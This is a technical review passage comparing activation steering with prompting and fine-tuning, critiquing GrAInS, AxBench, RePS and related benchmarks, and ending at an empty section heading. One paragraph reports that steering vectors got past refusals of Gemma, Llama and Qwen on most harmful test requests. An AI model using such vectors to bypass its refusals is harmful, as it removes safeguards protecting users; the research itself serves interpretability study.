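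Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, found much the same in image generators. They took six models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to spell requested words correctly. They froze the original versions and fitted vectors to imitate the improved models. The vectors differed between layers and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt, and they recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they imitated.

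One set of vectors can help a model spell different words, an effect Meral and colleagues traced to attention between the image and the prompt. An image token's attention to the text depends on the dot product between a list of numbers for that token and one for each word. If the vector shifts all the words' lists equally, the dot product still changes by a different amount for each image token. For example, if two image tokens each give 20% of their attention to the text, a change of +1 in the first token's scaled dot product raises its share to 40%, while a change of −1 in the second's lowers its share to 8%.

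Two of their other results support the sceptics. Vectors computed by averaging the activation differences between the original and improved image models, instead of by fitting, recovered only 12% to 79% of the improvement. After supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw a fictional person it had never seen, fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. Constant vectors seem better suited to strengthening what a model can already do than to teaching it something new.

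### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering with its alternatives. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The training data for each concept are 72 answers that incorporate the concept and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself.

The researchers then used each method to try to bring the concept into answers to ten unrelated instructions. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which the researchers placed before the user's instruction. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the 72 answers that contained the concept. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that worked best on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. They did not adjust prompting or fine-tuning for each concept in this way, so the test favoured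 steering in this respect.

The scores use the same scale of 0 to 2 as in the RePS experiments:

| Method | Average | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | **0.894** | 0.698 | **0.731** | **1.075** | **1.072** |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | **0.701** | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
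| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting scored nearly four times as high as the difference of means. Its lead was larger on the bigger model, presumably because that model is better at following an instruction to mention something irrelevant.

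The results support changing weights less clearly, because the paper counts LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it trains a change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, nearly matched LoRA in the smaller model at layer 10. The clearest divide in the table is between methods that train on the desired output and methods that compute a direction from recorded activations.

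Even that divide depends on the settings. A vector trained with an ordinary language-modelling loss averaged 0.026 in AxBench, the worst score of all, but the same kind of vector averaged 0.65 on the same four layers in the RePS experiments. Similarly, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders come close to AxBench's LoRA score when researchers use labelled examples to choose the features.

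AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The difference of means did best, scoring 0.942, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Probes scored 0.940, although their weights were nearly useless for steering, much as Li and colleagues had found for truthfulness. Integrated Gradients scored 0.426, worse than guessing, but detecting concepts is a different task from choosing which tokens to mask.

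### Emotions

Emotional tone is closer to what people usually want from steering than mentions of apple trees. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express emotions such as anger and joy. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the model's free text, and the model also answered a multiple-choice question about its current emotion. The table shows some of their best results for each approach. They used LoRA for both kinds of fine-tuning.

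| Method | Intended emotion in free text (%) | Intended emotion in multiple choice (%) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3 | 100.0 | 4.6 |
| Difference of means at two middle layers | 74.6 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Probe weights at all layers, high λ | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 |

Only the strong vector applied at all layers beat the prompt on free text, and it ruined the writing. The difference-of-means vector, applied at two middle layers, did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on free text and far better on multiple choice, but was slightly less fluent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that vectors control the intensity of an emotion more finely than prompts do. Adding words such as "slightly" to a prompt changed the perceived tone but didn't affect which words the model produced in word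 completion and recall tests.

### Adding a concept and removing one

In all these tests, the model has to express something. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also tests how well each method removes toxicity. It uses SmolLM3-3B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

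For the first task they chose 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, golf and the colour purple, and had another model write 400 sentences about each. They compared five methods:

- a prompt such as "You are an expert of carrots"
- LoRA fine-tuning on the 400 sentences
- Inference-Time Intervention
- CAA
- Linear AcT, which learns a linear function that makes activations on ordinary text resemble those on text about the concept

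Each combination of method, model and concept produced 1,000 continuations of generic requests such as "Tell a story". OLMo2, a 32-billion-parameter model, rated each continuation from 0 to 2.

The researchers checked these ratings by scoring 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, and another 200 for toxicity. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.86 for toxicity, 0.78 for the presence of the concept and 0.62 for fluency, but only 0.46 for following the instruction, where the judge's scores were too high. For example, when asked to "explain a belief", a model might define the word "belief", which the judge usually accepted but the researchers did not.

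Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept, producing text that was both more relevant and more fluent. In the base models, steering could express a concept strongly only with a large loss of fluency, often because the model repeated itself. For example, Linear AcT made SmolLM3-3B repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, CAA had the best balance of relevance and fluency. Steering also became less effective as the models got larger.

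Steering barely worked in the instruction-tuned models. The text stayed fluent and followed the request, but it mentioned the concept hardly more often than unsteered text did. Macocco and colleagues stress that this is awkward because companies deploy instruction-tuned models as chatbots.

This can't be true of steering in general, because AxBench, GrAInS and the emotion tests all found effects in instruction-tuned models. The steering may have been too weak. Steering that is strong enough to have an effect usually damages the output somewhat when it fails, and here most outputs looked the same as unsteered ones. Where the vectors are added may also matter. Macocco and colleagues added the CAA vectors to the output of attention, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added theirs to the running total between layers.

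The ranking reversed for toxicity, which all three steering methods reduced more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin, although the advantage was smaller in instruction-tuned models. The test prompts were written to provoke toxic text, and an instruction to be nice has to compete with them, whereas a steering vector acts whatever the prompt contains. However, the toxicity ratings didn't account for coherence, so broken text could count as a success. Toxicity was also the only thing the researchers tried to remove.

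Finally, they tested perplexity, which papers on steering often use to measure fluency. It measures how unpredictable a text is to a separate model, and lower is supposed to be better. Across 48 combinations of model and method, its correlation with the judge's fluency ratings was zero. A passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the fluent sentence "What is the sound of the carrot?" had one of 50.3. The share of distinct words in a text matched the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It detects repetition but might miss subtler damage.

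### Was LoRA given a fair chance in GrAInS?

GrAInS beat LoRA in ten of its twelve main comparisons, six on text and six on images. This is not strong evidence against sceptics of steering, because the LoRA training was not competitive. Nguyen and colleagues trained LoRA at rank 16 for ten iterations, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and batches of 16 examples.

The rank is reasonable, but the learning rate looks too low. Macocco and colleagues tried three rates for their LoRA training. The model's error stayed too high at 0.00001, twice the rate in GrAInS, and training was unstable at 0.001, so they chose 0.0001, 20 times the rate in GrAInS. They used different models and a different task, so the best rate for GrAInS's tests could differ.

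By a rough calculation, such training can change the weights very little. LoRA normally starts with the matrix B at zero. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update, so after ten updates the numbers in B would be no larger than about 0.00005. LoRA still raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 6.5 points, so an "iteration" may have been a full pass through the data. With 50 examples, that would mean about 40 updates and a limit of 0.0002.

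Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings of the steering methods on held-out questions, but they list only one setting for LoRA. It is also unclear how many examples LoRA was trained on. Even so, LoRA had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.461 against 0.473), in addition to its narrow win on FaithEval. The results show that GrAInS beats a short LoRA run with conservative settings. A fair test would tune LoRA's learning rate and training time on the same held-out questions used to choose λ.

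### What each method costs

Nguyen and colleagues quote 30 to 3,600 minutes for LoRA, which is six to 700 times as long as GrAInS takes on a vision-language model.

The LoRA run they describe should have been much quicker. GrAInS needs about 500 gradient calculations for 50 prompts, with five steps for each of two responses. Training LoRA on ten batches of 16 preference pairs would need 320. If each calculation took as long as in GrAInS, LoRA would finish in about three minutes on the vision-language model. Ten full passes through 50 pairs would take about ten minutes. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that the quoted range describes much larger training runs.

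GrAInS also slows text generation by about 3.6%. On a GPU that runs all day, that is roughly 50 minutes of lost work, more than the lowest figure for training a LoRA. A developer can merge LoRA's matrices into the original weights, after which they add no computation. A developer could merge a constant vector into a bias in the same way, but norm rescaling prevents this because it requires computing the norm of every activation.

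Trained vectors take more compute to make. Meral and colleagues needed up to 17 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, for each image model, and they started from models that others had already trained.

Prompting takes no setup, but the model has to process the extra text with every request. Ostermann and colleagues rate its reliability as mixed because small changes in the wording or in the order of examples can change the result. Even so, a developer who wants a model to adopt a tone or talk about a subject should try a prompt first, since it takes the least effort and usually performed best in these tests.

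### Persona vectors and use by developers

Companies take part in research on steering. Apple researchers worked on Macocco and colleagues' study, and Alibaba researchers worked on Xu and colleagues'. Both papers report experiments, so they are little evidence of whether companies steer the models they sell.

Developers could also use steering while they fine-tune a model. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, represent character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations with and without the trait, takes the difference between their means, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can monitor how far a model's activations lie along the vector, or subtract the vector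 to suppress the trait.

Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted traits, which a developer can correct by subtracting a vector afterwards or prevent by adding the vector during training. Suppose the training data reward a sycophancy level of 3 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the level reached 3. If the developer adds a vector worth 2 throughout training, the model is already at 3, so training doesn't push the weights towards more sycophancy. When the developer then removes the vector, the level falls back to 1, and the model keeps whatever else it learned from the data.

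## Whether attribution explains the gain

GrAInS beat CAA in all six text comparisons, but the two methods differ in more than attribution. CAA, as Panickssery and colleagues published it, records activations at the answer letter, averages the differences and adds one vector at one layer to the tokens after the prompt. GrAInS masks tokens in the prompt, takes principal components, steers every token at every layer and rescales the result. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested several of them in ablations, experiments that change only one part of a method.

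### Better tokens make a better vector

The main ablation changed only how GrAInS chooses its tokens. It compared Integrated Gradients with random selection, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row gives CAA's scores from the main experiments.

| How GrAInS chose tokens | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | FaithEval | Average |
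|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradients | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | **71.13** | 58.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | **47.37** | **60.94** | 70.94 | **59.75** |
| CAA (no attribution) | 44.62 | 58.89 | 69.32 | 57.61 |

The choice of tokens clearly matters within GrAInS. Choosing them by Integrated Gradients scored 6.9 points higher on average than choosing them at random, and that gap is more than twice GrAInS's largest lead over CAA on any text test. But CAA, which uses no attribution, scored higher than GrAInS did with plain gradients and only about half a point lower than GrAInS did with SmoothGrad.

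The unsteered ToxiGen score is uncertain, because it is 48.10 in this ablation but 51.19 in the main results. GrAInS scored almost the same in both (60.94 and 60.98), so the ranking of the methods probably stands. The gain from random tokens on ToxiGen is much less certain, at 4.6 points with the lower unsteered score and 1.5 with the higher one. CAA's share of GrAInS's average gain hardly changes, from 78% with the lower score to 75% with the higher one.

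Random tokens are also an odd control for this method, because GrAInS subtracts one set's vector from the other's. If both sets are random, v₊ and v₋ measure the same thing and should lie close to the same line. The subtraction then either nearly cancels the vector or doubles it, depending on their signs. A more informative control would randomly divide the six highest-scoring tokens between the two sets.

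Masking randomly chosen tokens still raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 4.3 points. One possible reason is that every TruthfulQA prompt begins with the same instruction of about 50 words, which warns against common myths. Random masking would mostly remove words from this instruction, so the vector might partly represent the instruction.

The test of plain gradients may be unfair too. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, but Nguyen and colleagues' formulas for plain gradients and SmoothGrad omit this step. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, −1) and the gradient is (3, −3). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 6, which is roughly how much the output would fall if the embedding became zero. Adding the gradient's entries alone gives 0, so the token looks irrelevant. GrAInS needs positive and negative scores,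 so it presumably adds the gradient's entries. If so, the ablation removes two steps at once, averaging along a path and multiplying by the difference from the baseline.

*Jacobian Scopes* compared Integrated Gradients with gradient times input, the fairer baseline. It tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating German into English. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell. A larger fall suggests that the method found tokens the model relied on.

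Integrated Gradients, with 20 steps, beat random choice in all 12 combinations of model and task. But gradient times input clearly beat Integrated Gradients in six of them, performed practically the same in five, and did worse only on translation with Gemma-3 4B. These results may not carry over to GrAInS, which scores a difference between two responses and ranks helpful and harmful tokens separately. If they do, GrAInS could choose its tokens about as well with one gradient calculation per response instead of five.

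### About half the gain depends on the principal component

A second ablation replaced the principal components with averages. A third steered only the best single layer. The scores are accuracy for TruthfulQA and the share of preferred responses with the higher log-probability for SPA-VL, both in percent:

| Method | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | SPA-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.41 | 53.21 |
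| CAA | 56.74 | 53.60 |
| GrAInS with averages | 56.17 | 56.03 |
| GrAInS with principal components, best layer | 58.97 | **58.96** |
| GrAInS with principal components, all layers | **59.85** | 58.90 |

When it used averages instead of principal components, GrAInS scored just below CAA on TruthfulQA but stayed 2.4 points ahead on SPA-VL. The principal components account for 44% of its gain over the unsteered model on TruthfulQA and 50% on SPA-VL. Steering one layer worked almost as well as steering all of them, so the number of layers doesn't explain the lead over CAA. Steering only the last prompt token lost most of the gain, and removing the rescaling damaged general capability.

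The formulas help to explain why GrAInS with averages resembles CAA. When GrAInS subtracts the average of δ₋ from the average of δ₊, the activation for the full prompt cancels out:

v = average of [ h(prompt with the negative tokens masked) − h(prompt with the positive tokens masked) ]

This vector is a difference of means over contrast pairs, like CAA's, except that masking creates the pairs automatically. Attribution saves the work of writing them, but the pairs are not necessarily better than handwritten ones.

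Nguyen and colleagues prefer principal components because they think averaging can cancel the signal when the differences vary in size across examples. But vectors cancel when they point in opposite directions, not when they differ only in length. If helpful tokens pushed the activations in opposite directions on different prompts, no single vector would suit all of those prompts.

Vector length may be a better explanation. A principal component has length 1, while the length of an average depends on the data. Activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, so averages probably steer later layers much more strongly than earlier ones. Principal components distribute the steering strength differently across layers, and also give the helpful and harmful tokens equal weight. Scaling the averages to length 1 would show whether principal components point in a better direction.

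The ablations also tested attribution only on Llama, using principal components, and aggregation only on Qwen, using Integrated Gradients. Neither test took a principal component of CAA's own differences. Im and Li did try principal components on CAA-style pairs and found them worse than the difference of means.

### Failures observed in GrAInS

GrAInS fails mostly by undercorrection, or changing the answer too little, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the fixed steering strength, λ, is the cause. They credit the rescaling with preventing overcorrection. A vector that points in a poor direction could also leave the answer unchanged. Raising λ on the failed questions would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers became correct, λ was too small, but if they became incoherent or wrong in new ways, the direction was probably poor.

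Selecting more than three tokens per set for Llama, or five for Qwen, also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. With larger sets, GrAInS presumably starts masking tokens that hardly affected the answer, and it moves the prompt further from normal text. The exact peak deserves little weight. If it was measured on the tuning questions, of which there were only about 77, each answer changes accuracy by 1.3 points.

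### Failures it could inherit from Integrated Gradients

Other possible failures are inferences about GrAInS, although researchers have measured some of them in other uses of Integrated Gradients.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) recommends a baseline input for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to the output itself. GrAInS doesn't guarantee this. Even when the whole prompt consists of zeros, a model may give one response a higher probability, perhaps because it is shorter. Suppose f, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other, is 2 for the blank prompt and 1 for the real one. The scores then add up to −1, although the preferred response is still the more probable one for the real prompt.

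Padding tokens, which fill up short inputs, are an alternative to zeros as the baseline, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that ordinary language models haven't learned to read padding as missing information either. Running GrAInS with both baselines on the same 50 prompts would show how often the choice changes which tokens it selects.

The five integration steps GrAInS uses with Llama and Qwen may also be too few. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The approximation error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. Qwen's error varied more and fell more slowly, so the researchers used 1,000 steps for it.

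Normalisation probably makes this worse. A transformer layer rescales its input before using it, so embeddings of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) are practically the same after rescaling. Much of the change in the output may therefore happen very close to the zero baseline, where *Jacobian Scopes* found the largest gradients. GrAInS takes its first step a fifth of the way along the path, so it could miss that change.

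Attribution scores can add up to the wrong total and still be ranked correctly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used integrated-gradient steps to score a model's internal parts rather than its input tokens, and repeated its main analysis with one to seven steps. The measured effect was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. A few steps can therefore be enough, but here using three instead of four would have hidden most of the effect.

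The completeness check would measure the error in GrAInS with very little computation. Repeating a few prompts with 500 steps would then show whether the error changes which tokens rank highest.

GrAInS also records activations for masked prompts, which are unlike anything the model saw in training. Part of δ₊ may therefore come from the presence of three blanks rather than the loss of three particular words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes a similar problem in tests of attribution methods: deleting tokens can shift the input away from normal text, which is why many tests replace them with a baseline instead.

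If GrAInS used averages, much of that reaction would cancel, because both masked copies contain the same number of blanks. It instead computes a principal component for each set separately, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed. Still, blanks alone can't easily explain why masking the negative tokens made the models favour the preferred response while masking the positive ones did the opposite.

### Failures in combining the examples

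GrAInS has to set the arbitrary signs of two principal components at every layer, or 56 signs in total for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the software chose them at random, about a quarter of the layers would have the right vector, a quarter would have it backwards, and the rest would have one sign right and one wrong. GrAInS's gains are too consistent for random signs to be likely, so its code probably sets them by some rule. The paper confusingly describes v₊ − v₋ as the direction from desirable to undesirable behaviour, although GrAInS adds this vector to get desirable behaviour.

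Standard software for principal components usually centres the data first by subtracting the average, which may also remove the shift that GrAInS is meant to capture. Suppose three prompts give δ₊ values of (10, 2), (10, 0) and (10, −2), so that masking consistently changes the first number by 10. The first principal component is (1, 0), the direction of this shared shift, if the data aren't centred, but (0, 1) if they are, which leaves the shift out.

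Nguyen and colleagues argue that the component is reliable because it explains 70% to 90% of the variance. In this example it explains 97% without centring and 100% with it, so a high percentage doesn't show that the component points in a useful direction. Nguyen and colleagues don't state whether they centre the differences. Without centring, the principal component and the average may point in nearly the same direction, which would make length the more likely reason for the gap between them. Anyone who reimplements GrAInS can check this by comparing the two directions at each layer.

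### What an attribution score reveals about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether raising one feature would raise the output. The proof requires a sufficiently rich class of possible models, which ordinary neural networks easily provide.

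A function of one variable shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One function rises steadily from 0 to 2. Another rises from 0 to 3 at x = 1, then falls steadily to 2 at x = 2. Completeness gives the input a score of 2 in both cases, but raising the input slightly would increase the first function and decrease the second. The plain gradient at the input is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. A score of zero is just as ambiguous, since a function can return to its starting value and still be steep there.

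In experiments on eight datasets of images and tables, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods can fail. They advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then test the model directly by running it many times.

The theorem may not count against GrAInS, because it concerns small changes near the input, while GrAInS replaces a token completely. In the example, moving x from 2 to 0 lowers both functions by 2, as the score predicts. The proof also considers a large class of models, and a method that can fail on some of them may still work on the language models people use. *Jacobian Scopes* provides some evidence that it does, because the tokens that Integrated Gradients chose mattered more than random ones in every test.

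Even for complete replacement, though, the scores are guaranteed to be exact only when the inputs don't interact. For example, if the output is x₁ × x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, each input gets a score of ½, yet setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1. Words in a prompt interact in similar ways. "Not" and "blind" may have a large effect together even if each has almost none alone.

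A simple alternative to attribution, in line with the advice to test the model directly, is to mask each token in turn and measure the change in f. For 50 prompts of 80 tokens and two responses each, this would take 8,000 forward passes, compared with about 500 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients. Nguyen and colleagues reject methods of this kind as requiring too much computation, which is a reasonable objection for images with thousands of visual tokens. For short text prompts, the amount of computation seems acceptable, and the results would show how many of the selected tokens are the most influential.

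### Tracing how a finished vector acts

Attribution can also help explain an existing steering vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses a version of Integrated Gradients to trace how refusal vectors affect Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The integration path runs from the unsteered activations to the steered ones in ten steps. This avoids the problem of a blank baseline, because every point along the path is the same model with weaker steering.

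They scored the connections between the model's attention and feed-forward parts, kept the most important ones and set all the others to their unsteered values. Keeping between 8% and 11% of the connections preserved 85% of the effect on the model's choice of words. The remaining connections preserved almost none of it. This tests the scores directly and is stronger evidence than the axioms provide.

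The three vectors compared for Gemma and Llama were a difference of means, one trained with a language-modelling loss and one trained with RePS. They pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet they worked through largely the same connections (about 90% overlap), and the connections that mattered for one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others. The vectors were also about equally effective, getting past the models' refusals on 80% to 85% of harmful test requests.

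If this holds for other behaviours, vectors from GrAInS and CAA might also work through the same parts of a model, even if they point in different directions. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer per model, but it could be tested with their method.

The vectors mainly changed what information attention carried between tokens, and had little effect on which tokens it drew from. Holding the attention scores at their unsteered values weakened steering by 8.8% on average, while holding the information at its unsteered values weakened it by 64%. Cheng and colleagues also used gradients to choose which numbers in a vector to keep, and could set 85% to 96% of the numbers to zero while retaining most of the effect. Keeping the largest numbers instead worked well until about 80% were removed, so attribution helped mainly beyond that point.

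The method in *Deep Noir* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) picks a layer and uses gradients on ten labelled examples to select one to four attention heads to steer. It sets every number in the steering vector to zero except those it assigns to the selected heads. In one ablation on classifying spam with a small Llama model, the complete method raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 21 points, while steering without head selection lowered it by 5 points.

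Vector length may again explain part of this result, although it looks like strong evidence for attribution. Keeping only the numbers for one of 32 heads makes a vector five to six times shorter, if its numbers are of similar size. Restoring the other heads' numbers without lowering λ would steer the model far too strongly. A fair control would keep the same number of randomly chosen positions and tune λ again.

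Bobe and colleagues repeated one experiment with five random seeds and found a gain of 14.0 ± 7.2 points. Their sets of examples were small, so GrAInS may vary less between runs. But its leads over CAA on text are only 1.6 to 3.1 points, and much smaller variation could account for them.

### The missing experiment

To find out how much attribution contributes, researchers could give CAA everything else that GrAInS has. Both methods would use the same 50 preference pairs, steer every token at every layer and apply the same rescaling. The researchers would scale every vector to length 1, set the signs by the same rule and tune λ on the same held-out questions. Only the source of the activation differences would vary:

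- preferred and dispreferred answers, as in CAA
- prompts with tokens masked according to Integrated Gradients
- prompts with tokens masked according to gradient times input
- prompts with the same high-scoring tokens divided at random between the two sets

Each version would need to run with both an average and an uncentred principal component. Using five seeds, each with a different draw of 50 pairs, would produce 40 vectors for each model and test. At GrAInS's rate of 96 seconds per text vector, building them would take about an hour on one GPU, though tuning and testing would take longer.

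The researchers should also publish how often exactly one of two methods answers a question correctly. If this happens on 10% of the 690 TruthfulQA questions, the difference between the methods' accuracies has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and GrAInS's lead of 2.75 points over CAA with Llama would be a little over two standard errors. If it happens on 20%, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the lead could easily be due to chance.

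If the upgraded CAA matched GrAInS, attribution would be a convenient way to make contrast pairs but not the reason for the higher scores. If GrAInS stayed ahead with both averages and principal components, attribution would explain the gain. The existing ablations make the first outcome more likely on TruthfulQA and the second more likely on SPA-VL.

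## Steering every token or only some

GrAInS selects influential tokens to build a vector, then adds the vector at every token. Where to add a vector is a separate choice. An operator could steer the whole prompt and response, a few tokens of the prompt, or only the points in a response where a mistake is likely.

Nguyen and colleagues compared steering every token with steering only the last token of the prompt. The scores are accuracy for TruthfulQA and the share of preferred responses with the higher log-probability for SPA-VL, both in percent:

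| Where GrAInS adds its vector | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | SPA-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51.41 | 53.21 |
| Last prompt token | 53.86 | 54.34 |
| Every token | **59.85** | **58.90** |

Steering only the last prompt token kept 29% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 20% on SPA-VL. Nguyen and colleagues argue that steering this token affects only the prediction of the next one, while steering every token maintains the effect as the response grows.

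This can't be the whole explanation. Later tokens attend to the last prompt token, so steering that token can affect more than one prediction. And if the model answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions with a single letter, there was hardly any response to steer, so most of the advantage must have come from steering the question.

The test may also understate how well steering a single token works, because the paper doesn't mention choosing a new λ for it. A larger λ might have made up for leaving the other tokens unsteered. Norm rescaling limits this, though, since even an enormous λ can only turn the activation until it points along the steering vector.

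### Four prompt tokens can be enough

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results by steering fewer tokens. They added a trained vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and not to the response.

Steering only prompt tokens can affect the whole response because a model processes the prompt before it writes anything. At each layer, it stores the information that later tokens will need from each prompt token, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token. Steering a prompt token changes what the model stores for it in all later layers, and attention can carry that change to every token of the response.

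BiPO and RePS learn only the vector v, so somebody then has to find a good strength λ for each concept by generating and rating hundreds of responses. Bao and colleagues learn λ and v together. The model receives the product λv, and their analysis of very wide networks implies that the two learning rates should be roughly reciprocal, so if λ learns faster, v has to learn more slowly. For activations with n numbers, they start λ at a multiple of √n and each number in v at around 1/√n. If n is 2,500, λ starts at a multiple of 50 and each number in v starts at about 0.02.

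The theory doesn't give the exact multiples, so they were chosen by grid search, and the results depended heavily on the choice. But the search is done only once for each layer of a model, and the settings can be reused for every later concept.

The next table shows AxBench scores, on the usual scale of 0 to 2, for vectors trained on preference pairs:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
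|---|---|---|---|
| RePS: every token, λ chosen for each concept | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Every token, λ trained | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Four prompt tokens, λ trained | **0.803** | 0.905 | **1.102** |
| Prompting | 0.698 | **1.075** | 1.060 |

Steering four tokens worked better than steering all of them in every model. On Qwen2.5-32B, training λ accounts for 0.035 of the improvement over RePS, and steering fewer tokens accounts for 0.120. The improvement is about three standard errors, even though the Qwen test used only 100 concepts. The improvement on Gemma-2-9B means little, because when Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS experiment on that model, RePS scored between 0.831 and 0.906 depending on which instructions they used to choose λ.

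Steering every token does worse partly because λ is hard to choose. Choosing λ for RePS using the test instructions raised its score to 1.138 on Qwen2.5-32B and 1.022 on Gemma-2-9B, above prompt-only steering on both. Those scores are too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck, but they suggest that adding a vector at every token can work well if the operator finds the right strength.

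### What happens to arithmetic

Bao and colleagues also tested the steered models on a shortened version of GSM8K. The models had to solve each problem while the vector pushed them to mention an unrelated concept. In another test, the user told the model to avoid the concept. The table gives results for vectors trained with a language-modelling loss. Accuracy is in percent, and the other scores run from 0 to 2.

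| Method | Gemma-2-2B: GSM8K accuracy | Concept in the maths answers | Score when the user forbids the concept | Qwen2.5-32B: GSM8K accuracy | Concept in the maths answers | Score when the user forbids the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | – | – | 97.0 | – | – |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 1.12 | 0.10 | 93.4 | 1.55 | 0.13 |
| Every token | 10.7 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 6.6 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
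| Every token, half the λ | 33.6 | – | 0.10 | 82.0 | – | 0.15 |
| Four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 78.2 | 1.02 | 0.71 |

Steering every token of Gemma-2-2B cut its maths accuracy from 79.0% to 10.7%, while steering four prompt tokens cut it to 50.5%. But with only four tokens steered, the model largely stopped expressing the concept. The maths prompts contain worked examples and run to about 1,000 tokens, and four steered tokens seem to have had little influence on what Gemma wrote after them. That weak influence would help explain the higher accuracy.

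The result for Qwen2.5-32B is more convincing. Steering four tokens and steering all of them introduced the concept equally well, but accuracy was 78.2% with four tokens and 6.6% with all of them.

Halving λ is simpler and preserved slightly more of Qwen's accuracy than prompt-only steering did, but it made the steering easy to override. When the user forbade the concept, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.15, about as low as with a prompt instead of steering. Prompt-only steering kept most of its effect in this test, although steering every token at full strength was the hardest to override.

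The accuracy figures may overstate the damage for concepts related to programming. A steered model sometimes wrote correct Python code for the problem without stating the final number, which Bao and colleagues counted as wrong.

### Why the two results can both hold

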